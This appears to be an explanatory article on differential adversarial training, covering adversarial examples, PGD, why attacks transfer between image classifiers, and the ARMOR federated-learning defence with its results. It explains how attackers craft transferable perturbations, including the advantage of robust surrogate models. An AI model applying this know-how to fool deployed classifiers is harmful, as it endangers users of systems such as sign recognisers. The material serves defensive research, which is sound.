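# Differential adversarial training: giving each client a different model so that one attack does not work on all

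## Why distributing one model to many users spreads its weaknesses

Differential adversarial training protects machine-learning models that many people use. Most of the work on it concerns classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs such as photographs into classes. An attacker can alter an input slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and if every user runs the same classifier, the same altered input works against all of them. Differential adversarial training gives each user, or client, a version trained on different altered inputs or towards a different target. Ideally the versions agree on ordinary inputs but fail on different altered ones.

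Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, start with the example of a company that sells self-driving cars, all with the same road-sign classifier. A malicious buyer feeds thousands of images to the sensors of their own car and watches how it reads them, until they find a pattern of stickers that makes a stop sign pass for a speed-limit sign. They then put the stickers on a real stop sign and wait for other cars to drive by. The buyer could hardly run some 10,000 probes on a stranger's car, but they don't need to, because the classifiers are identical and whatever fools one fools the rest.

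Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign, and a research classifier misread it in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They had built the classifier and knew everything about it. Commercial cars are harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used publicly available models to craft previously published attacks, then tried to hide signs from four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and vehicle, 28 had no effect, and the other two worked every time. One likely reason is that many cars store a sign, once detected, until they have passed it, so the stickers have to work at every moment when the sign could be detected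 and stored. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this, the success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even with full knowledge of the model.

The car example probably overstates how easily stickers work on the road today, but it does not overstate the danger of identical copies. The commercial tests did not examine that danger, because their attackers had no copy of the victim's system. The buyer in the example owns a copy and can check at home whether a pattern also defeats the system's memory.

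### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, and a norm is the rule for measuring that change. For an image, the L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, while the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes three pixels by 8, −6 and 2 brightness levels, the L∞ size of the change is 8 and its L2 size is √104, or about 10.2. The change is therefore within an L∞ budget of 8 but exceeds an L2 budget of 8. These budgets describe stickers poorly because stickers change a small area a great deal, so results for pixel budgets do not automatically hold for them.

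The standard way to search for an adversarial example within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label and θ the model's parameters. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and the step size α sets how far each pixel moves. Finally, the projection Π moves any pixel that has left the allowed set $S$ around the original back to the edge of that set.

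In this example, ε = 8 in the L∞ norm and α = 2. Three pixels started at 120, 64 and 200, and earlier steps have moved them to 127, 60 and 200. The gradient is now 0.03, −0.5 and 0.001. Its signs are +, − and +, so this step moves the pixels to 129, 58 and 202. The first pixel may not exceed 128 (120 + 8), so the projection sets it back to 128. The other two are within bounds. The next step starts from 128, 58 and 202 with a fresh gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes only a single step of size ε.

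### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

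The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ to a given image that most raises the current model's loss. The outer minimization is the training, which chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution $D$. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, replaces the originals with the altered images, and updates the parameters as usual.

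PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the searches ended at many different places with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The variety of end points also suggests that differential training has plenty of adversarial examples of the same image to choose from when giving different ones to different clients.

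Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% under seven steps of PGD run on the network itself with an L∞ budget of 8; with twenty steps, it was 45.8%.

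A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which model the attack was crafted on. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and uses them against another. The transfer rate is the share of examples that fool the surrogate and also fool the other model. When Mądry and colleagues crafted the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy of their network, the network's robust accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when the attack was run on the network itself. The two copies had the same design and training method but different random starting points. This difference weakened the attack, but the copies still shared many weaknesses.

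### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. The guide reports that recent black-box attacks that query the model usually need fewer than 1,000 queries to succeed, well below the number in the car example.

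When everyone has the same model, a user who can read the parameters of their own copy has white-box access to everyone else's. When the copies differ, the attacker's copy is only a surrogate for the victim's, and an attack built on it has to transfer to the victim's copy. Differential adversarial training aims to make attackers rely on transfer, and its value depends on how poorly their attacks transfer.

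### Federated averaging

In federated learning, many clients train a model together without handing over their data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the basic procedure, federated averaging. It was designed with phones in mind, because their photographs and typed text are too private or bulky to upload. The server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains it for a while on local data and returns the updated parameters. The server averages these, giving more weight to clients with more data, and sends out the result for another round. If a client with 300 examples returns 0.2 for some parameter and a client with 100 examples returns 0.6, the new shared value is 0.3.

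The procedure depends on the models staying close to one another. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random parameters, the averaged model performed badly. When both started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. Each round therefore begins from shared parameters, and at the end everyone receives the same model.

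When every client has the same model, a malicious client can use its own copy to craft attacks that work on the others, which are called internal attacks. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client that studies its own spam filter to write messages that get past everyone else's. The attacker does this on its own machine after training has ended, so neither the server nor the other clients can detect it during training. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment with 40 clients, federated averaging reached a clean accuracy of 93%, but internal attacks using ten steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 4.5 reduced accuracy to 0%. *ARMOR*, a federated-learning framework built on differential adversarial training, was designed to address this weakness.

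The same experiment shows why two simple remedies would not work. An outsider who trained a surrogate model by the same method, but with a different random seed, still cut accuracy to 2%, so a new seed gave these undefended models almost no protection. Clients who trained entirely alone kept 33% accuracy against one another's attacks, but their clean accuracy was only 38%. Their models were hard to attack largely because they had learned different things, and learned them poorly, from small and lopsided sets of data.

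### Three deployments in which copies can differ

In federated learning, no single party holds all the training data, and attackers can read the parameters of their own copy of the model. The server usually sends every client the same model, but it can instead send each client its own version at the end. Kim and colleagues class an internal attacker's access as white-box under federated averaging, black-box when clients train alone, and grey-box when clients train together but adapt their models to their own data.

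A seller with many buyers, as in the car example, has all the data and full control over training. Zhang and colleagues assume that buyers can only query their copies, either because the model runs as a remote service or because protected hardware hides the parameters. But a seller with thousands of buyers needs thousands of models, and the computation needed to train them jointly so that they differ grows with the square of their number.

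A provider can also train several models and hand them out at random, as *What's in the box?!* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2021) proposes. It may distribute them all from the start or hold some back until attackers have broken the one in use. The attacker gets full access to one model, and any other user has the same model with probability 1/m, where m is the number of models. Abdelnabi and Fritz trained between three and eight models. Even with eight, one user in eight shares the attacker's model, and Zhang and colleagues object that this probability is too high for pools of the size achieved so far.

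The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Abdelnabi and Fritz's set of four CIFAR-10 models on images altered to attack one of them. Each row is the model used to craft the attack, and each column is the model tested on the altered images. The attacks used 20 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of about 8 brightness levels.

| Attack crafted on | Model 0 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
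| Model 0 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 95.8 | 89.9 |
| Model 1 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 92.2 | 88.8 |
| Model 2 | 88.8 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| Model 3 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 0.0 |

The zeros on the diagonal mean that no model resists an attack on itself. Off the diagonal, accuracy averages about 93%, close to the set's clean accuracy of 94%. If attacker and victim each draw a model at random, the victim's expected accuracy is the average of all sixteen cells, 69.6%, but a user whose model matches the attacker's has no protection.

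### Separate copies and ensembles

An ensemble is also a set of models, but all of them process the same input, and the system combines their outputs by a vote or an average. An attacker must therefore shift those outputs enough to change the combined result.

Suppose a provider has three models and an adversarial example fools one of them. If every user gets the majority answer of the three, everyone still gets the right answer. If the provider instead gives each model to a third of its users, a third of them get a wrong answer. If the example fools two of the three models, the majority answer is wrong for every user, while under separate deployment a third of them still get the right one.

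Low transfer between models helps both an ensemble and a set of separate copies, but against different attackers. Someone with white-box access to an ensemble can optimise against all its members at once, and low transfer makes it harder to find one small perturbation that fools several of them. When each user has a separate copy, the attacker usually holds just one, and low transfer protects the users who have the others. A training method devised for ensembles may therefore also be useful for separate copies, but its published scores are not enough to show whether it is. Abdelnabi and Fritz took three models trained by an earlier ensemble method and treated them as separate copies. Under seven-step PGD attacks transferred from one model to another, accuracy averaged 58.8%, compared with 96.2% for three models they had trained to resist transfer. The earlier method was designed to resist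 attacks on the whole ensemble, and stronger attacks of that kind later removed much of the robustness it had gained.

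## Why an attack on one model often works on another

Two undefended models with the same design and kind of training share most of their weaknesses. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, Li, Gao and Wang (2023) trained copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at an L∞ budget of 8. The transfer rate between two centrally trained copies was 91.5%.

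Models with different designs share fewer weaknesses. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used twice that budget to craft attacks on a ResNet-50. A plain iterative attack, close to PGD, made VGG-16, an older network of the same broad family, misclassify 36.5% of the altered photographs. A vision transformer, which has a quite different design, misclassified only 7.5%. Clients in federated averaging must share one design, because the server averages their parameters one by one, so differential training starts with models that share more weaknesses.

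### A linear example

The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and answers according to the sign of the sum. Suppose classifiers A and B both work this way, with weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$ of length 1, and the correct label $y$ is either +1 or −1. B's margin on an image $x$ is $y\,w_B \cdot x$. When B is right, the margin is positive and equals the distance from the image to B's decision boundary, the surface where B's answer changes.

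An attacker who holds A and has an L2 budget of ε does the most damage to A by moving the image straight along A's weights, so the perturbation is $\delta = -\varepsilon y w_A$. Its effect on B depends on the angle θ between the two weight vectors:

$$y\,w_B \cdot (x+\delta) = y\,w_B \cdot x - \varepsilon\,(w_B \cdot w_A) = y\,w_B \cdot x - \varepsilon\cos\theta$$

The attack therefore cuts B's margin by ε·cos θ. With ε = 0.5 and a margin of 0.3 on B, it transfers only if cos θ is at least 0.6, which means θ is about 53 degrees or less. At 30 degrees the cut is 0.43 and B gets the image wrong. At 60 degrees the cut is 0.25, which leaves B a margin of 0.05. At 90 degrees the attack does not change B's margin, and beyond 90 degrees it increases it.

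The angle needed to protect B grows with the attacker's budget. If the attacker may move the image by 1 instead of 0.5, a cosine of 0.3 is enough for the attack to transfer, so it works at any angle up to about 73 degrees.

### Gradients and the choice of surrogate

Deep networks have no single weight vector that decides the answer. For a small change to a given image, though, the gradient of the loss plays the same part. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, showed that if the attacker moves the image a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss rises by roughly

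$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \ell_B \rVert_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\nabla_x \ell_B$ is the victim's gradient and θ is now the angle between the two models' gradients at that image. The length of the victim's gradient sets how much damage a white-box attack could do, and the cosine is the fraction of that damage that carries over. If the victim's gradient has length 4 and ε is 0.5, an attack on the victim itself raises its loss by 2, while an attack from a surrogate at 60 degrees raises it by 1. A later training method, TRS, rests on formal bounds that use the same alignment.

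Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten 8s and 9s, with classifiers that ranged from linear models to neural networks and random forests. They trained the surrogates on different images from those used to train the victims, and never queried the victims. The more closely two models' gradients aligned, the closer a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Simple surrogates, which were trained to keep their parameters small, transferred better on average than complex ones of the same type, and did about as well with a fifth of the training data. The main results also held for Android malware detectors.

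They attribute the advantage of simple surrogates to the variance of the loss, meaning how much a model's loss at a given point changes after retraining on a fresh sample of the same data. A complex model's loss has bumps that reflect its particular training sample, and an attack that climbs one of these bumps can end up at a point where the victim's loss has none. A malicious client therefore need not craft attacks directly on the copy they received, and may do better with a smoother model that they train themselves.

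The formula holds only close to the original image, because a deep network's gradient changes direction as the image moves. An attack with many steps follows every change in the surrogate's gradient, including changes that don't occur in the victim's gradient. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, one-step FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. The plain ten-step attack fooled the surrogate on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. Adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier steps' direction into each new step, raised VGG-16's error rate to 57.9%, and correcting each step with the average gradient over nearby images raised it to 70.8%. With the same two refinements, the vision transformer's error rate was 14.5% and then 31.9%. A low transfer rate under plain PGD can therefore result from the attack as much as from the models.

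Alignment also cannot explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other, since the angle between two gradients at the original image is the same in both directions. Li and colleagues compared a federated model with a centrally trained one, stopping the training of both at 90% clean accuracy. Attacks crafted on the federated model fooled the central one 97.7% of the time, while attacks in the other direction succeeded 71.9% of the time. A test of separate copies therefore needs to run attacks in both directions for each pair.

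### Overlapping directions of attack

A model can usually be attacked in many directions besides the gradient. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a model on the same image. They first proved the maximum number for a roughly linear loss. If an attack succeeds whenever the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least α, there are at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular attacks, rounded down.

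In the linear example, α for classifier B is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and 1/0.36 is about 2.8, so B has two perpendicular attacks. If the budget were five times the margin, α would be 0.2 and B would have 25. The number of perpendicular attacks grows with the square of the budget, which makes it more likely that some of one model's attack directions also work on another.

Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, with an L2 budget of 5. On average, they found 44 perpendicular attacks per image on the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the other network. Random mixtures of the attacks fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the other network 89% of the time, so the successful perturbations fill a region. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, shared fewer attacks. On average, 15 attacks per image worked on the surrogate and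 about two of these transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

According to *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), the distance to the decision boundary grows with each dimension added to the space of perturbations, mostly over the first few, and this distance varies less in an adversarially trained network. If that holds generally, a robust model has many directions of attack that are almost equally good, and blocking the best one adds little protection.

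Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' boundaries. Along an adversarial direction, the digit network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and a second network's boundary was another 0.32 away. A perturbation slightly larger than needed to fool one network is therefore likely to fool the other. When they adversarially trained the second network, using an early method that predates PGD training, the gap grew to 0.63. A perturbation would then need a size of about 2.3 to cross both boundaries, which is still less than half the budget. Researchers have since used the same distance to compare clients in federated learning.

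### Shared fragile features

These measurements describe how models resemble one another but do not explain why networks that start from different random parameters end up with similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the resemblance to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to an average of zero. With labels of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

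$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

A feature is robust if it remains useful when an attacker changes each image to lower $y \cdot f(x)$ as much as the budget allows. Suppose the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is 0.4. If the attacker can lower it by 0.1 on every image, the average is still 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.6, the average falls to −0.2, so the feature is fragile and points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both kinds of feature, because both help on unmodified images. Models trained on the same kind of data tend to find the same fragile features, and a perturbation that reverses one of these features affects every model that uses it.

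To show that fragile features are real patterns in the data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong. They assigned each original class a different target class, altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly until an ordinary classifier placed it in the target class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that still looks like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat", for example. A new model trained only on this set classified 43.7% of unmodified test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Relying on the visible features would have led the model to the wrong classes, so it must have learned from the small perturbations. When the new labels were random, accuracy was 63.3%, but that version is weaker evidence because some visible information can leak into it.

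A further experiment linked these features to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from those images, the more often ordinary adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained model of that architecture. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if the models shared features.

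Not all adversarial examples fit this account. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a model without using any generally predictive feature. They do not transfer to other models, and a new model cannot learn to classify from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and take them as support for their explanation of transfer. These examples are encouraging for differential training because they show that a model can have weaknesses that other models don't share.

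### Why accurate models cannot differ without limit

If fragile features help a model to be accurate, a model can avoid sharing them only by giving up some useful information or finding a substitute. Tramèr and colleagues examined this limit with an attack that uses no surrogate. They computed the average image of a 3 and of a 7, then shifted each test image a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class average to the other, which left the digits readable to a person.

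| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

On this task, linear and quadratic classifiers were accurate only if they leaned towards the difference between the class averages, so the shift works to some degree against any accurate one. The convolutional network resisted the shift best, probably because its inner layers preserved the shift's direction less well.

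Two models can share this kind of weakness even when the angle between them is large. The weights of the linear classifier in the table had a cosine of 0.55 with the direction between the class averages, an angle of about 57 degrees. Suppose two linear classifiers both make that angle with the class-average direction, but on opposite sides of it. They are then about 113 degrees apart, and an attack along one classifier's weights increases the other's margin. Yet a shift of size ε along the class-average direction cuts both margins by 0.55ε. A client who tests only attacks crafted on their own copy would miss this shared direction, although anyone with similar data can compute it.

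Tramèr and colleagues also showed that the limit depends on the data. They altered two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s, giving the pixels opposite signs in each 3 and the same sign in each 7. A linear classifier cannot use this pattern because neither pixel alone indicates the digit, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two values and identify the digit from the sign of the product. Before the change, attacks transferred between the two classifiers more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, small perturbations could still fool each classifier, but a perturbation that fooled one did not fool the other. Adding the two perturbations fooled both.

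That dataset contained two separate signals, and a model could reach high accuracy using either one. Natural images may contain many partly independent signals or only a few, and the number limits how much accurate models can differ. Tramèr and colleagues did not establish whether any real dataset behaves like their artificial one.

Ordinary variation in training does not make models differ much in which attacks work on them, even if larger differences are possible. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measures how similar models are by how well attacks transfer between them, and compares 69 architectures. Changing the random starting point, learning rate or other training settings affected similarity less than changing the architecture did. A seller can give clients different architectures, but federated averaging requires a shared one, so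 the differences have to come from what each client's model is trained to do.

### Adversarial training can make models more alike

Adversarial training discourages a model from using fragile features. If only a limited set of robust features remains, models trained this way may all learn the same ones. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence for this from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

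Earlier studies had shown two networks the same photographs and compared their representations, the numbers computed in their inner layers. This can exaggerate the similarity, because a network that detects fur and one that detects floppy ears will both respond to photographs of dogs that have both. Jones and colleagues instead started from an unrelated image and changed it step by step until one network's representation of it matched that network's representation of a chosen photograph. The resulting "inverted" image contains the features that this network uses but not necessarily the ones that usually accompany them. They then showed the inverted image to a second network and checked whether its representation also matched the one it computed for the photograph.

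Their blog post, *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, reports that the average similarity between undefended architectures is 0.67 on ordinary photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and quite low on inverted images. Making a network more robust raised its similarity to every other architecture, including those with little or no robustness.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, even networks from different families, ResNet and VGG, shared most of their invariances, which are changes to the input that leave a network's representation unchanged.

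Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with more measures of similarity and more datasets. They confirmed that on the full ImageNet data, networks' representations become more similar as robustness grows. With ordinary images, similarity did not rise consistently on a 100-class subset of ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, but with inverted images it rose on all three datasets. Robust networks gave the same answers to ordinary photographs less often than undefended networks did. This difference seemed to arise in the last layer, which turns the representation into an answer, and retraining only that layer increased agreement.

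The 2025 results weaken the claim that robust networks are all much the same, but they give little support to differential training. Inverted images resemble an attack more closely than ordinary photographs do, because the procedure changes an image until one network responds to it as something else. On these images, both the representations and the answers of robust networks converged. Two copies that disagree on ordinary photographs may therefore still share weaknesses. However, inverted images have no perturbation budget, and the main experiments did not test whether attacks transfer.

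Adversarial training also remains useful as models grow more similar. In the formula for the victim's loss, it can shorten the gradient, which reduces the damage from every attack, while raising the cosine, so a larger fraction of the remaining damage transfers. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was far more robust than an undefended one, but an attack crafted on an independently trained copy still did roughly 60% as much damage to it as a white-box attack.

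### Robust models as surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested transfer directly in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They crafted targeted attacks on surrogates, which were versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives one particular wrong answer. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an L∞ budget of 16. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against four victims without adversarial training. The surrogate's robustness is the L2 budget used in its training, with pixel values from 0 to 1. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

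| Surrogate's robustness | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 v2 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0 | 15.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 64.5 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Training the surrogate with a very small amount of adversarial training nearly doubled the success rate against VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold against the vision transformer. Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network uses features that overlap with those of every other network they tested, while two undefended networks may each use fragile features that the other does not. With more adversarial training, the surrogate stops using some fragile features that undefended victims depend on, which would explain why success against the first two victims falls again in the last row.

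Attacks from undefended surrogates did not transfer to victims that had undergone strong adversarial training, even though the perturbations were larger than those the victims had trained on. The success rate rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. The 2026 benchmark is consistent with this result, since a better attack algorithm did not make up for an unsuitable surrogate. With an undefended surrogate, averaging gradients over nearby images nearly doubled VGG-16's error rate compared with the plain iterative attack, but it raised an adversarially trained victim's error rate only from 39.7% to 41.9%.

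Under differential adversarial training, every client receives an adversarially trained model. A malicious client therefore already has the kind of surrogate whose attacks transfer best to the other clients' models. Testing with transfer attacks crafted on undefended surrogates does not cover this attacker.

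## ARMOR and its differential adversarial training procedure

Researchers at Beihang University in Beijing and PowerTensors.AI, a company in Shanghai, published *ARMOR* in February 2023. ARMOR runs ordinary federated averaging until the last round. The server then makes one copy of the finished model for each client and trains each copy a little further, towards a different target and on different adversarial examples. This training happens on the server, so clients do no extra work.

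The attacker is one client that behaves honestly during training, then turns malicious or is taken over after receiving the final model. It has only its own training data. It knows the parameters of its own copy and of the global model, which the server sends out in every round.

### Attack success, transfer and differential model robustness

The attacker takes a set of clean images and alters them. Let $D_X$ be the images that another client's model X classified correctly before the alteration, and $S_X$ the ones among them that X gets wrong afterwards. The attack success rate on that client is

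$$\mathrm{ASR}_X = \frac{|S_X|}{|D_X|}$$

The adversarial transfer rate (ATR) of a single altered image $d$ is the share of the other clients that it fools. With K clients in all, and $n(d)$ clients that classified the original correctly but get the altered version wrong, it is

$$\mathrm{ATR}(d) = \frac{n(d)}{K-1}$$

The average adversarial transfer rate (AATR) is the mean of this figure over all the altered images.

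Suppose the attacker alters ten images, eight of which a client had classified correctly, and the client now misclassifies two of those eight. The attack success rate on this client is 2/8, or 25%. The client's contribution to the AATR is 2/10, or 20%, because the AATR divides by all ten images, including the two the client got wrong before the attack. By these definitions, the AATR can never be higher than the average attack success rate.

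The Beihang team calls its goal differential model robustness. A system has this property, for an accuracy limit ρ, a transfer limit τ and a given perturbation budget, if

$$\min_j \mathrm{acc}(X_j) \;\ge\; \mathrm{acc}(Y) - \rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{AATR} \le \tau$$

where $Y$ is the global model, $X_j$ is the copy that client j receives, and acc is clean accuracy. With ρ = 0.08 and τ = 0.2, no client may lose more than eight percentage points of accuracy, and an adversarial example may fool at most a fifth of the other clients on average. The accuracy condition applies to the worst-off client. The published tables give only the average accuracy over clients, so they cannot show whether a system meets it.

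### Reference models, adversarial examples and the training loss

In the last round, each client sends in its locally trained model as usual, and the server averages them all into the global model. For each client, the server then averages a random subset of the local models into a second model, which *ARMOR* calls a sub-federated model. This model serves as that client's reference. The parameter η is the proportion of clients in each subset. With 40 clients and η = 0.25, each reference is the average of ten local models, and there are about 848 million possible subsets.

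The server uses the references to decide in which direction to change each copy. It does not hand them out, because they are less accurate than the global model. Adding random noise to the parameters would also make the copies differ, but the team argues that enough noise to stop attacks would reduce accuracy too much. Using a reference at least moves the copy towards another working model. Performance was much worse when the reference was a single client's model (η = 1/K), probably because each client had seen only a few of the classes.

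The server then prepares a different set of adversarial examples for each client. For each set, it selects different images from a labelled public dataset and runs PGD on the global model with different random choices. The server therefore has to hold training data, which it normally doesn't need to do in federated learning.

Finally, the server trains each copy, which starts out identical to the global model, to minimise

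$$L = L_{\mathrm{ce}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{sim}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. ARMOR adds up the cross-entropy on each clean image and on its altered version, then averages over the images. The other term compares the copy with its reference on the altered images:

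$$L_{\mathrm{sim}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\left(1 - \frac{X_k(d_i)\cdot Y_k(d_i)}{\lVert X_k(d_i)\rVert_2\,\lVert Y_k(d_i)\rVert_2}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is one of the N altered images, and $X_k(d_i)$ and $Y_k(d_i)$ are the lists of class probabilities from client k's copy and from its reference. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so the bracket is zero when they point the same way. The switch $t_i$ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so only a random share p of the images enters the comparison. The factor λ sets the weight of the comparison.

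The loss therefore pulls each client's copy towards its own reference. It has no term that directly pushes two clients' copies apart, so they separate only as far as their references differ.

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. On an altered image, the copy gives the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the reference gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The cosine is 0.54, so the bracket is 0.46. With λ = 500 and p = 0.1, this adds about 23 to the loss on average, while the cross-entropy on the same altered image is only 0.36. Training will move the copy towards the reference's wrong answer until their probabilities nearly agree.

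This probably explains both why the method works and why it reduces accuracy. The references have had no adversarial training, so each misclassifies some of the altered images, and a copy trained to match its reference picks up some of the same errors. These errors differ between references, so an attack that exploits one copy's errors often fails on another. But picking up errors also makes a copy less accurate, and the team reports that copies make more errors as λ grows.

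### Results for digits and photographs

The team tested nine system sizes, from 10 to 50 clients in steps of five, on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains photographs. To imitate clients with different kinds of data, the team sorted the training images by label, cut them into blocks and gave each client three blocks of MNIST or four of CIFAR-10. With 35 clients, each had about 1,700 digits or 1,400 photographs from a few of the ten classes.

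The MNIST model was a small convolutional network trained for 50 rounds, and the CIFAR-10 model was a VGG-16 trained for 500. The server used 1,000 public images to make adversarial examples. On MNIST, PGD took 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, it took 20 steps of size 0.008 with a budget of 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels. The team describes no separate settings for the attacker.

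The attacker used only images that its own model classified correctly before they were altered and incorrectly afterwards. Without ARMOR, all clients have that same model, so the attack success rate and the AATR are both 100%. The table, taken from the full results of *ARMOR*, gives the percentages with ARMOR.

| Dataset and clients | Accuracy without ARMOR | Accuracy with ARMOR | Attack success rate | AATR |
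|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 98.33 | 90.12 | 16.76 | 28.82 |
| MNIST, 35 | 98.38 | 90.35 | 15.21 | 20.45 |
| MNIST, 50 | 98.38 | 87.07 | 14.60 | 18.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 73.27 | 51.58 | 24.70 | 41.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 35 | 72.28 | 51.88 | 26.09 | 35.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 70.07 | 51.70 | 26.71 | 34.54 |

With 35 clients on MNIST, ARMOR reduces attack success from 100% to 15.21%, but clean accuracy falls by eight percentage points. The error rate on ordinary digits rises from 1.6% to 9.7%, almost six times as many mistakes. With 35 clients on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls by 20.4 points, and the clients' models misclassify nearly half of all ordinary photographs. Across all nine system sizes, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by between 17 and 22 points.

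The attack success rate excludes images that a client misclassified before the attack, so it makes inaccurate models look better than they are. If the 26.09% rate held for ordinary test images, a CIFAR-10 client would classify about 38% of altered images correctly. The attacker's images were easier than average for the other clients, which classified 66.72% of the originals correctly and would classify about 49% of the altered versions correctly. On MNIST, the corresponding estimate for ordinary test images is 77%.

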